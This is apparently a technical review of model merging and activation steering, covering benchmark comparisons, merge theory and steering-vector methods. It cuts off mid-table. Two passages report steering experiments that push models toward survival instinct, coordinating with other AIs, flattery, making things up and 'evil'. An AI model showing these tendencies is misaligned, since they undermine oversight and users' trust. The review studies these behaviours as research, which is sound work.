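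The alternative is multi-teacher distillation, which trains one student on all the subjects and has each expert grade the student's answers in its own subject. A published SmolLM3 model made this way averaged 31.2%, two points below the merge, though it was slightly better at following instructions. This comparison is rough because the scores come from separate runs, and the mathematics scores average 64 answers per problem for one model and eight for the other. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches under the same conditions and found them about equal, with merging ahead by 0.4 points at 4 billion weights and 0.5 at 8 billion. Distillation better preserved the ability to follow instructions.

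### The effect of the test set-up

The two studies tested the same Qwen experts but reported very different scores on code and science. Wu and colleagues measured about 63.5% on code and 62.2% on science, while Zhou and colleagues measured 37.5% and 45.0% on the same released problems. The two studies' scores on instruction following and tool use are within two points of each other. Something specific to the code and science tests, such as a length limit or the way the grader finds the answer, probably lowered the scores in Zhou and colleagues' later study.

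This matters because code and science produced the largest gain and the largest loss. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the unedited starting model already scored about 59% on code, compared with 41.2% for the best merge in the other study. Their merge of the five experts raised the code score by less than a point. It also raised the science score by 1.2 points, whereas science fell by nine points in the other study. The two teams used different coefficients, which may explain part of the difference. But a gain of 3.7 points is hard to interpret when a change of set-up can move the score by 26 points.

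The merge by Wu and colleagues clearly beat the mathematics expert on mathematics problems. At 4 billion weights, it scored 54.9% on the 2025 AIME competition and 61.6% on the 2026 one, compared with 52.3% and 58.4% for the expert. The researchers attribute this to related subjects helping one another. Training on mathematics alone raised the science score by about 5 points, almost as much as training on science did, and training on science also improved mathematics. The merged model therefore adds several updates that each help with mathematics. Ordinary joint training can also beat the expert. At 8 billion weights, a model trained on the pooled data in one reinforcement learning run scored 45.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 41.4% for the merge and 39.2% for the mathematics expert.

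Wu and colleagues could not distinguish the merged, jointly trained or distilled model from the starting model by pass@32 on the AIME problems. The merged model was more reliable on problems that the starting model could already solve. The results give no sign that merging enabled the model to solve new problems, though a test with 60 problems from two competitions could easily miss a few.

### Mathematics in Japanese

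In Crisostomi's simple example of combining skills, merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese gives a model that can code in Japanese. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged three models made from Mistral-7B, one specialised in Japanese and two in mathematics (*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, 2024).

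They used DARE with TIES and gave each source two settings, its coefficient and the share of its weight changes to keep. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES searched for the best six numbers as follows:

1. Draw a small group of candidate settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution around a starting guess.
2. Build the merged model for each candidate and count how many of 1,069 mathematics problems it solves in Japanese.
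3. Move and reshape the distribution towards the candidates that did best.
4. Repeat until 1,000 candidates have had a trial, and keep the best.

The problems were Japanese translations from the GSM8K test set, because the mathematics models had already trained on the training set. The final test used 250 other GSM8K problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

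They also ran a standard set of Japanese benchmarks that included the same 250 problems under another protocol, with worked examples in the prompt. The table gives both scores.

| Model | Main test, no worked examples | Benchmark set, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 29.6 |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4 | 38.8 |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Merged model | 52.0 | 50.0 |

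A second search chose a sequence of layers from the merged model and the Japanese one for the text to pass through. This raised the main score to 55.2%, but the network had 10 billion weights and was no longer made by weight arithmetic alone.

The lead over the best source is 22 points in the main test and 11 in the other. The worked examples probably helped the sources more because part of their difficulty was in presentation. WizardMath solves 83.2% of GSM8K problems in English, so it can do the mathematics. Akiba and colleagues found two kinds of improvement in a larger merge made by stacking layers. In some cases the mathematics model had reasoned correctly but replied in English, and the merge only changed the language. In others the mathematics model had misunderstood the Japanese question or made an error in reasoning, and the merged model answered correctly. They don't report how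 common each kind was.

The search accounts for much of the gain. A merge with the same method and standard settings scored 35.2%, only 5 points above the best source, so feedback from the 1,069 problems added another 17 points. The search fitted the merge to this kind of problem and this way of grading, but it did not simply memorise the test, because the final problems were different and six numbers cannot store the answers to a thousand problems. Fine-tuning the source models on the same problems reached 43.2% at best and usually damaged their general Japanese ability, while the merge improved it.

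The settings the search found also make sense. The three coefficients added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the sources' changes instead of averaging them. It kept far more of the Japanese model's changes than of the others'. That model had been pretrained on a further 100 billion tokens, and DARE works badly on changes made by further pretraining.

In a repetition with 13-billion-weight models, merging sources that scored 13.2% and 8.0% produced a model that scored 31.2%. Akiba and colleagues also show examples in which a merged model solves problems that need both arithmetic and knowledge of Japanese culture. These problems test combined skill better than translated ones do, because a mathematics model might fail them even in English. But a few chosen examples don't show how often the merged model succeeds.

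### Tests that need both skills

According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a test of combined abilities should use new tasks that need several of them and compare the merged model with every source. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems for testing how language models generalise, applies a stricter condition, counting a problem as compositional only if a model cannot solve it by naively applying each skill separately. Translated word problems may not meet this condition, since a model could translate the question, solve it in English and translate the answer back.

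In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) chose a task closer to that standard. They used GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, such as pies cut into 425,558 pieces each. A small model makes mistakes in such arithmetic, so it has to understand the problem and then write a program that computes the answer. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-7B on mathematics and another on code, then merged the two. They gave every model eight worked examples.

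| Model | GSM-Hard problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.9% |
| Code model | 8.0% |
| Mathematics model | 14.2% |
| One model trained on both sets of data | 18.8% |
| Merged model | 21.1% |

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have solved problems that neither source could. The starting model solved 5.9% of the problems. The mathematics model solved 8.3 percentage points more than the starting model, and the code model 2.1 points more. Together, the sources should therefore have solved at most 5.9 + 8.3 + 2.1 = 16.3%, which leaves about 5% that only the merged model solved.

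The argument assumes that each source still solved every problem the starting model had solved. Fine-tuning often makes a model forget things, and without this assumption the two sources could have solved entirely different problems, together covering 14.2 + 8.0 = 22.2%, more than the merged model's score. Checking which problems each model solved would settle the question, though the result would still rest on one attempt per problem.

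Part of the merge's lead over joint training may come from keeping to the required format. The merged models wrote a program more than 99% of the time, while the jointly trained model did not always write one. The merge also used a little gradient descent, on a sample of the two training sets, to set a separate coefficient for each source in each layer. Fixed coefficients of 0.5 gave a lower score. In a test of robustness to prompt formats, which combined three sources, joint training beat every merging method.

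In a broader study, *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) found that such combinations often fail. They fine-tuned models on five language tasks, each in a different language, and tested the merged model on new pairings of task and language. For example, if one source learned to answer questions in English and another to summarise in Korean, the test might ask for a summary in English. They did the same with images, training one classifier on sketches of fruit, another on photographs of birds, and so on through 24 categories.

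Tam and colleagues report that merging methods often struggle with the new pairings. In the language tests, the methods that best preserved performance on the sources' own tasks tended to do worse on the new pairings, while in image classification the two scores rose together. Merging more sources usually lowered scores on the original tasks and raised them on the new ones, much as in the PaLM-2 study. A developer who chooses a merging method by how well it preserves the original skills could therefore pick one that combines them poorly.

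### Merging as adding log-probabilities

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, offer a theory of when combination should work. They run expert A, expert B and the starting model side by side, and compute the score of each possible next token y as

log p_A(y) + log p_B(y) − log p₀(y)

They then convert the scores back into probabilities. The formula has the same form as the plain sum of two task vectors, θ_A + θ_B − θ₀, but it combines the models' outputs instead of their weights.

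Suppose there are two possible next tokens and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the probability of the first token.

| Situation | Expert A | Expert B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A differs from the starting model | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both prefer the first token | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| They prefer different tokens | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The combined model follows A exactly when only A differs from the starting model, but becomes too confident or undecided when both experts differ from it. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if at most one expert differs from the starting model at each step, the combined model follows whichever expert differs, and follows the starting model at steps where none does. Their example is a trigonometric proof that needs two identities. Each expert can apply one of the identities, and the starting model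 can do the algebra in between. The combined model can finish the proof if no step needs both experts and each expert applies its identity at the right point, even when another expert has written part of the proof.

This predicts that a new skill is most likely to appear on long problems that switch repeatedly between skills. Suppose the expert trained for a difficult step gets it right with probability 0.9, while the other expert and the starting model each do so with probability 0.01. On a problem with one step of each kind, expert A alone succeeds 0.9% of the time and the combined model 81%. But A would solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts about 90% of the time, so solving it is not clearly a new skill. With three steps of each kind, the combined model still succeeds 53% of the time, while A's chance of solving the problem even once in 256 attempts is about 1 in 5,000.

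The theory applies exactly to merged weights only when the models are linear and each expert changes different outputs. For real transformers it is an approximation with some empirical support. In their interference study, Zhu, Li and Cai used the same formula to predict a merged model's next-token probabilities, and the errors were fairly small compared with the edit's total effect.

Kumar and colleagues first tested the rule on small transformers that copy a string of letters. One expert had learned to change every A to K, and another every M to B. The combination made both changes correctly in every test string. They then combined published mathematics and code experts for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. On the programming test HumanEval+, the combination solved 30.5% of the problems, compared with 24.4% for the code expert. On the mathematics test GSM8K, it solved 41.2%, compared with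 50.2% for the mathematics expert.

If the theory's condition had held, the combination would have matched the relevant expert on each test, so both the gain and the loss show that the experts' effects overlapped. None of the four language-model benchmarks required both mathematics and code, so the experiment did not test the theory's main prediction. With more than two experts, the output soon turned to gibberish. The researchers suspect that the experts had conflicting effects on when the output should end, since every expert influences that decision.

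### The missing measurements

No merge of language models has yet passed the test for a new skill. The letter experiment's design comes closest, because the task needs both experts, but it combined outputs rather than weights, and the skills were trivial. The best candidates on real tasks are the Japanese mathematics and GSM-Hard results. In both, the merged model's lead is large enough to take seriously even when the sources see worked examples. But neither study reports pass@k for the sources, which might solve the problems they failed if given ten or a hundred attempts.

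To find out, researchers would give every source and the starting model 256 well-prompted attempts at each problem, then check whether the merged model solves any problem that none of them solved. For Japanese mathematics, the sources should also be allowed to work in English and translate the result. With four models and 250 problems, this would take about 256,000 answers, compared with more than a million for the evolutionary search.

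A model trained jointly on all the sources' data should get the same number of attempts. Joint training is impossible for the Japanese merge because the developers of the source models did not publish all their training data. For GSM-Hard, the data are public and the models are small enough that the experiment would take little compute.

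## How does activation steering work?

Activation steering can work with a single model and a few prompts, whereas merging and transfer need at least one fine-tuned model.

### One pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, applied the method behind the maze network's cheese vector to language models and called it activation addition. They began with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per token. The procedure has four steps:

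1. Choose a prompt with the wanted property, such as "Love", and one with the opposite property, such as "Hate". Pad the shorter one with spaces so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", position by position.
4. Run the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the difference times a coefficient c to the first few token positions, and let the model continue.

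If h₊ and h₋ are the recorded activations and h is the residual stream for the user's prompt, the edited stream is

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

In one experiment, the positive prompt was "weddings" and the negative prompt was a space. Of the layers tested, adding the resulting vector at layer 6 worked best. More than 90% of the texts steered at that layer contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% of the unsteered ones.

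To test whether the vector simply acts like an extra word in the prompt, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. On sentences about weddings, the vector lowered perplexity by 12.5%, and putting the word "weddings" in front of the sentence lowered it by 11%. On unrelated sentences, the vector made almost no difference, while the extra word raised perplexity by 13%. The vector was more selective than the word, although a well-written prompt might do better than a single word.

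Some vectors failed. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" had little effect, and a vector meant to make the model shout after every mention of a goose produced gibberish. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French and found none, but a reader later made one work with prompts that began in English and switched to French. Failing to find a vector is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

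### Many pairs of prompts

A single pair of prompts differs in more ways than the intended one. "Love" and "Hate" have different spellings, for example, and appear in different phrases. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by a different answer letter. One letter marks the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other marks the opposite answer. For n questions,

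v = (1/n) Σ [a(qᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(qᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where a(q, y) is the residual stream at the answer letter y after question q. If the letter A marks the behaviour in about half of the questions, the difference between the letters themselves cancels out. The researchers then add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, so it acts on each token the model writes.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the positive activations are (2, 1) and (3, 0), and the negative ones are (1, 1) and (1, 2). The averages are (2.5, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), so the steering vector is their difference, (1.5, −1). Adding it to the state (1, 1) with a coefficient of 0.2 gives (1.3, 0.8).

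Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat. In the 7-billion-weight version, vectors had the most effect around layer 13 of 32. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-weight version assigned to the answer that shows the behaviour. The prompt is an instruction to behave that way.

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
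| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Making things up | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Flattering the user | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusing requests | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

For five of the seven behaviours, the vector and the prompt together had more effect than either alone. For flattery, the vector slightly lowered the score it was meant to raise. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so small differences mean little. All seven behaviours are tendencies rather than skills, and the model could already give either answer.

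### Why large coefficients break text

In the two-dimensional example, the steering vector has a length of about 1.8 and the state a length of about 1.4. With a coefficient of 0.2, the push is about a quarter as long as the state. With a coefficient of 2, it is about 2.5 times as long, and the new state is (4, −1). This ratio is the relative strength of the edit:

relative strength = |c| × length of v / length of h

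The same coefficient can have a different effect in different models and layers, because their activations differ in length. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that activations tend to get longer with depth, so a coefficient that works well early in a model may have little effect near the end.

Relative strength matters partly because many current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward block uses it. Suppose a steering vector is perpendicular to the state and has relative strength r. After rescaling, the original state's contribution is 1/√(1 + r²) of what it would be without steering. At r = 0.25 that is 97%, but at r = 2.5 it is only 37%, so the steering vector dominates the information about the topic, the grammar and the user's question.

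The new state may also be unlike any that the later layers received in training. In the example, the first number of each recorded activation is between 1 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 2, so (4, −1) is outside both ranges. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that ordinary activations lie close to a small region of the space, and that later layers become less reliable as the state moves away from it.

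One test of steering uses pairs of opposite answers to the same request, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the model's preference, and their sum measures how well it still does the task. If steering changes the probabilities from 2% and 2% to 2.7% and 0.3%, the ratio rises from 1 to 9 while the sum falls from 4% to 3%. In two models with 7 and 9 billion weights, the logarithm of the ratio rose linearly with the steering coefficient when the coefficient was small, then levelled off. The sum was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell in both directions.

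Scaling up weight changes produced curves of the same shape, so the trade-off is not unique to steering. The curves fit the researchers' account well, but rescaling could produce a similar decline. The sum also falls if the model becomes more likely to write an equally good review in different words.

Evaluations of whole texts show a similar pattern. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), raising the coefficient usually strengthened the target trait up to a low or moderate value and then weakened it, while coherence fell throughout. Text that makes no sense can hardly show a trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that strong uniform steering also damages text from Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model.

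A steering vector's strength relative to the residual stream does not fully explain its effect. In GPT-2-XL, the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" was about as long as the residual stream itself, yet steering still worked with a coefficient of 10. This is probably because activation addition changes only the first few positions and not the last one, which determines the next token. Adding a wedding vector at the end of the prompt instead made the text incoherent.

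The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled each push by the typical length of the activations at that layer. In a model with 2 billion weights, this length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficient gave a push 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. If the scaling kept the relative strength about the same, something other than strength must have caused this. Layer 24 was close to the output, which left few layers to absorb the change.

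According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), people still choose the coefficient mostly by ad hoc tuning. Some newer methods vary it during a run. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that steer only the first k positions or reduce the coefficient steadily to zero. The method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) steers less when the activation already points in the desired direction, or when the prompt is unlike the examples used to compute the vector.

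### Function vectors from worked examples

Steering vectors can also come from prompts that demonstrate a task. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with a new word, a language model will often supply the new word's opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the activations that determine which task the model does. Hendel and colleagues discovered similar vectors at about the same time, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025).

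Todd and colleagues searched among attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, has 448 of them. The search went as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer show what the task is.
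3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the first step. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the ten heads with the largest average effect.

The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task. The researchers added it at the last token of a prompt that contained only the new word. Over six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translation, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% with GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% with Llama 2 70B. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave GPT-J an accuracy of only 9.5%, so choosing the right heads made a large difference.

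These tests used only questions that the model had already answered correctly after ten worked examples, so the scores measure how much of a known ability the vector can elicit.

### Sparse autoencoders and trained vectors

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

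Here b is a constant, each d is a direction and most of the f values are zero. Researchers label each direction by looking at texts in which its f value is high. To steer the model, they add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream. They don't need contrasting prompts for each new behaviour, but they must first train the autoencoder, and a label may not describe everything a direction does.

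*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used this approach to steer a model towards seven types of question. The match with the target type was above 0.9 out of 1 for four types and about 0.6 to 0.7 for the other three. An instruction in the prompt did fairly well on two types, but steering did better on the rest. Fluency again fell as the coefficient rose.

To train a steering vector by gradient descent, a researcher collects prompts x with desired outputs y and adjusts v to minimise

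−Σ log P(y | x, v)

This is the usual objective in fine-tuning, except that training changes only the vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) lists several related methods that train small edits to the activations, including ReFT and LoFiT. Researchers have also trained vectors for mathematics, which the next section covers.

### Rotations and subspaces

Addition changes the direction and length of the state. Directional ablation instead removes the part of the state that lies along the steering vector. If d is the vector scaled to length 1, the new state is h − (d · h)d. In the earlier example, this changes (1, 1) to about (0.77, 1.15), which is perpendicular to (1.5, −1). Ablation needs no coefficient, but it can't strengthen a behaviour.

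Vu and Nguyen rotate the state within a fixed plane. Turning (1, 1) by 30 degrees towards the steering vector gives about (1.37, 0.37), which has the same length. They argue that direction is what matters in models that rescale the residual stream, which makes addition and ablation special cases of rotation. An angle also only ranges from 0 to 360 degrees, while a coefficient can be any number.

A steering vector can still point in the wrong direction, whichever operation uses it. If most of the positive examples happen to be about cooking, the vector will partly represent cooking as well as the target concept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, filter out these unrelated concepts. They collect examples of many concepts and look for a small set of directions along which the target concept varies a lot and the others vary little.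 They then keep only the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions, and set the steering strength as a fraction of each token's activation.

One test of the filter used a training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector scored 46% lower than it did with a balanced set, and the filtered vector scored 12% lower.

Xenos and colleagues compared several steering methods on Gemma 2 9B. For expressing emotions, the unsteered model scored 23 out of 100, rotation 27, contrastive activation addition 79 and the filtered vector 89. Rotation may have scored low partly because they steered at one layer, while Vu and Nguyen apply their rotation throughout the model. A plain instruction scored 77 on emotions, but it beat every steering method on a broader set of concepts.

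### Steering as a bias term

Many parts of a network multiply their input h by a matrix W and add a fixed list of numbers b, the bias. Adding a steering vector v to the output with coefficient c gives

Wh + b + cv = Wh + (b + cv)

Adding a constant steering vector at every token position is the same as changing the bias. Activation addition changes only a few positions, so no change to the bias is exactly equivalent to it.

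LoRA's two small matrices, A and B, instead change the output by BAh, which depends on the input h. In the simplest case, this change equals (k · h)u, where k and u are fixed vectors. If k = (1, 0) and u = (1.5, −1), the change is (1.5, −1) for the input (1, 1), (0, 0) for (0, 1), and (−1.5, 1) for (−1, 1). A steering vector would add the same change for all three inputs.

LoRA can therefore make a change that depends on what the model is processing. It also has more parameters than a steering vector. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a steering vector has 4,096 parameters, LoRA with rank 8 has 65,536, and a full weight change has nearly 17 million.

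### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Training-free task vectors, from Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, turn differences in activations into input-dependent weight changes. Despite their name, they involve no fine-tuning. The method starts with a computed steering vector, scaled to length 1 and written s, and the average input μ that a weight matrix W receives. It decomposes W into terms with strengths σᵢ, input directions vᵢ and output directions uᵢ, as TSV-M does for weight changes. The edit is

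ΔW = s kᵀ, where k = Σ sign(μ · vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

The new weights are W + αΔW. Every input gets a push along s, with a size that depends on how strongly the input points along k. The signs ensure that the average input gets a positive push. ΔW is as large as W, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, so α gives the size of the change relative to W.

For example, let W double the first number of its input and leave the second unchanged. Its strengths are 2 and 1, for the input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. If the average input is (1, −1), then k = (2, −1). With α = 0.1, the average input gets a push of 0.3s, while the input (1, 2) gets none because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

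Perin and colleagues tested three traits on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows a judge model's scores, out of 100, for the strongest version of each edit that kept the text reasonably coherent.

| Trait | Unedited | Steering | Training-free edit | Task vector from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| Making things up | 17.0 | 61.5 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Flattery | 3.6 | 63.9 | 94.6 | 89.6 |

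The edit also beat steering on two of the three traits in Qwen2.5-7B and was less than a point behind on the third, flattery. It therefore comes close to fine-tuning in some cases without any gradient descent. But the steering vectors came from the model's own replies to prompts that induce each trait, so the model could already show all three traits.

Adding two such edits is the same as adding their steering vectors only if both edits use the same average input. In practice, each trait has its own estimate of that average, so the match is approximate. *Steer2Edit* (2026) also turns steering vectors into weight changes, but sets the strength of the change separately for each model component. *First-Order Steering* (2026) turns LoRA weight changes into steering vectors.

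### Can steering only amplify?

Let F be everything the model computes after the layer where the vector is added. The unedited model outputs F(h), and the steered model outputs F(h + cv). F is the same in both cases, and a fixed vector is the same for every input, so the model's existing layers must do any computation that depends on the input, such as finding a given country's capital. This is the usual reason for thinking steering can only amplify abilities a model already has. Turner and colleagues also doubt that steering could teach a model a new skill.

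Function vectors offer some evidence for this view. They work when Todd and colleagues add them in the early and middle layers, but their effect drops sharply in the late ones. If the vector for producing a word's opposite contained the answers themselves, it should also work near the output. It more likely starts a procedure that later layers carry out.

However, the argument doesn't rule out new behaviour. Suppose a later neuron receives two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. It outputs x + y − 1 if that is positive, and 0 otherwise, so it responds only when both inputs are 1. Adding a constant 1 to its input makes it respond when either one is 1, so it now computes "or" instead of "and" with the same weights. In a large network, one vector shifts the inputs to thousands of neurons, and the combined result could be a function that the unedited model never computes.

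*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can produce exactly. A prompt might still come close enough to have the same effect, and unusual activations don't in themselves make a model more capable. But a proof that steering only amplifies what a model can already do can't assume that every steering vector has an equivalent prompt.

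Trained vectors are another exception, because they can carry information from their training data. In 2022, Subramani and others trained vectors that made a frozen model reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold at most 8 kilobytes, which is enough for a page or two of text but tiny compared with the model's weights.

For computed vectors, the best candidates for something new are combinations. Turner and colleagues speculate that a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might have no prompt that produces eloquent mathematics, while steering could activate both abilities at once. Todd and colleagues tested a simpler combination. They built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list from three other function vectors:

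last capital = last item + first capital − first item

With this vector and no worked examples, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% with ten worked examples and 15% with a function vector taken directly from such examples. But the same method failed for other tasks. For translating the last word into French, the combined vector scored 6%, while worked examples scored 45%.

The 60% result shows that adding vectors can work better than a reasonable prompt. The vectors probably still elicited an ability the model already had, since GPT-J could already do the combined task about a third of the time, and the researchers did not test whether more attempts or a clearer prompt would have worked as well.

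## How much reasoning can vectors bring out of a base model?

Thinking models solve many mathematics problems that their base models get wrong. If adding a few vectors closes most of this gap without changing the base model's weights, the base model probably already had much of the ability. Researchers have tried this on open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families.

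### One trained vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and trained one vector for each layer, which they added to the residual stream at every token. They used reinforcement learning and rewarded a solution only if it had the correct answer in a box. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,536 numbers, so its vectors have 43,008 numbers, about one for every 35,000 weights.

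For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in the same way but updated either all the weights or only rank-4 LoRA matrices. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test after training on problems from the same dataset. Each figure is an average over eight answers to each of 500 problems.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
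| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

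In every row, the vectors produced at least about 80% of the gain from training all the weights, and in one row the gain was larger. The improvement also carried over between datasets. Vectors trained on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 48.7% on MATH, while full training on GSM8K raised it to 40.8%.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills that the base model already has. Their working assumption is that a steering vector can only amplify existing skills, which is not guaranteed, as the previous section explained. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the base model's starting scores.

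### Base scores near zero

Qwen2.5-1.5B probably scored only 0.6% on grade-school problems because it failed to put its answers in a box. Adding 43,000 numbers raised the score to 74%, and it seems unlikely that so few numbers could teach the model to solve that many more problems.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same base models with a plain question-and-answer prompt, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and another language model as the grader. Under these conditions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% on GSM8K and 39.1% on MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 74.0% and 66.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.6% and 32.3%.

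If Qwen2.5-1.5B starts at 51.9% on GSM8K, the vectors raised its score by 22 points instead of 73, and full training raised it by 27 instead of 78. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the vectors scored slightly below what Venhoff and colleagues found for the unedited model, and Llama 3.1 8B scored below their result for its unedited version even after full training. The two studies differ in prompts, grading and decoding, so small differences between their scores mean little. But if the higher baseline scores are roughly right, nearly two thirds or more of the vectors' gains on these base models came from better presentation and less random token choice.

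The same is true of the instruct model. Its GSM8K score rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, but Lin and colleagues had measured the unedited model at 86.5%. All of this is elicitation, and a better prompt or a more lenient grader could have produced much of it.

### What the vectors do at each layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time to see how each one works. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% before training, sampling tokens according to their probabilities. Full training raised this to 43.8%, and vectors at every layer raised it to 42.9%. A single vector reached about 40% at the best layers, near the middle of the network, but only about 21% at the two worst.

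With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the untrained model scored 24.8%, so greedy decoding alone achieves more than a third of the gain from full training. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it achieves two thirds of the gain: the model scored 11.7% with sampling, 21.5% with greedy decoding and 26.4% after full training. Greedy decoding might also raise the trained models' scores, but much of the effect of training was to make the model less likely to pick a token other than its top choice.

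The last layer's vector is the easiest to explain, because no later layer processes it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mostly made the answer more likely to start with the word "To", as in "To solve this problem". Putting "To" at the end of the prompt instead of using the vector raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points with either kind of decoding, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Greedy decoding and "To" together therefore bring the base model to about 35% without any vectors, roughly 70% of the way from 14.3% to the fully trained score. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

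The vector one layer earlier worked mainly through the last feed-forward block and hardly depended on changes in attention. It made the model more likely to write words about the process, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in Python code. The researchers suggest that the process words may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

The middle-layer vectors gave the best results, but how they work is still unknown. An early vector doesn't seem to produce the same change in the activations as a later one, because by the time its effect reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. The middle-layer vectors gained 25 points or more, much more than the word "To" did, so they are the most likely to affect the reasoning itself.

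### Moving vectors between related models

The same study moved vectors between models with the same number of layers and the same residual stream width. The table shows the gain each model got from another model's vectors, as a percentage of the gain it got from its own.

| Vectors trained in | Added to | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
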